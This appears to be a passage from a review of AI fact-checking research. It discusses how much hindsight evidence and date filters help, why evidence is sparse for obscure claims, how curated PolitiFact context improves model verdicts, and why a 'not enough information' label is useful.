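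The model was right 75.3 per cent of the time without any evidence. Hindsight in the strict sense added at most three points, in the first row. The larger gain in the second row shows what a fact-checker lacks when nobody has written about a claim yet, although some earlier pages probably existed but had no recoverable date. On a second dataset, QuanTemp++, the date restriction made no measurable difference because 91 per cent of the evidence passed the date filter.

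Older subjects can be poorly covered too. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that in SciFact-Open, a collection of scientific claims, fewer than a third of the claims have more than two relevant documents, although one has 24. A model's memory is unlikely to fill such gaps, since *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that models also recall facts better when the topic is more frequent. A system that combines search with memory may therefore be weakest on obscure subjects, where it has fewer documents to find and recalls facts less reliably.

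Retrieval works best when a fact-checker has already checked the claim. DeVerna and Yan (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. Web search helped only moderately, even though the fact-checks were online. Giving the models summaries from PolitiFact raised macro-F1 by an average of 233 per cent. These tests measured how well models find and read existing verdicts, which are not available for new events.

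A fact-checking system can be allowed to report that it lacks evidence. The prompt for *OpenFC* (2026), a fact-checking agent that searches the web, sets a cut-off date for evidence and allows the verdict "not enough information". A classifier trained only on the labels "true" and "false" cannot give that verdict. However, if evidence is scarcer for obscure subjects, more of the claims about them will go back to human fact-checkers unresolved.
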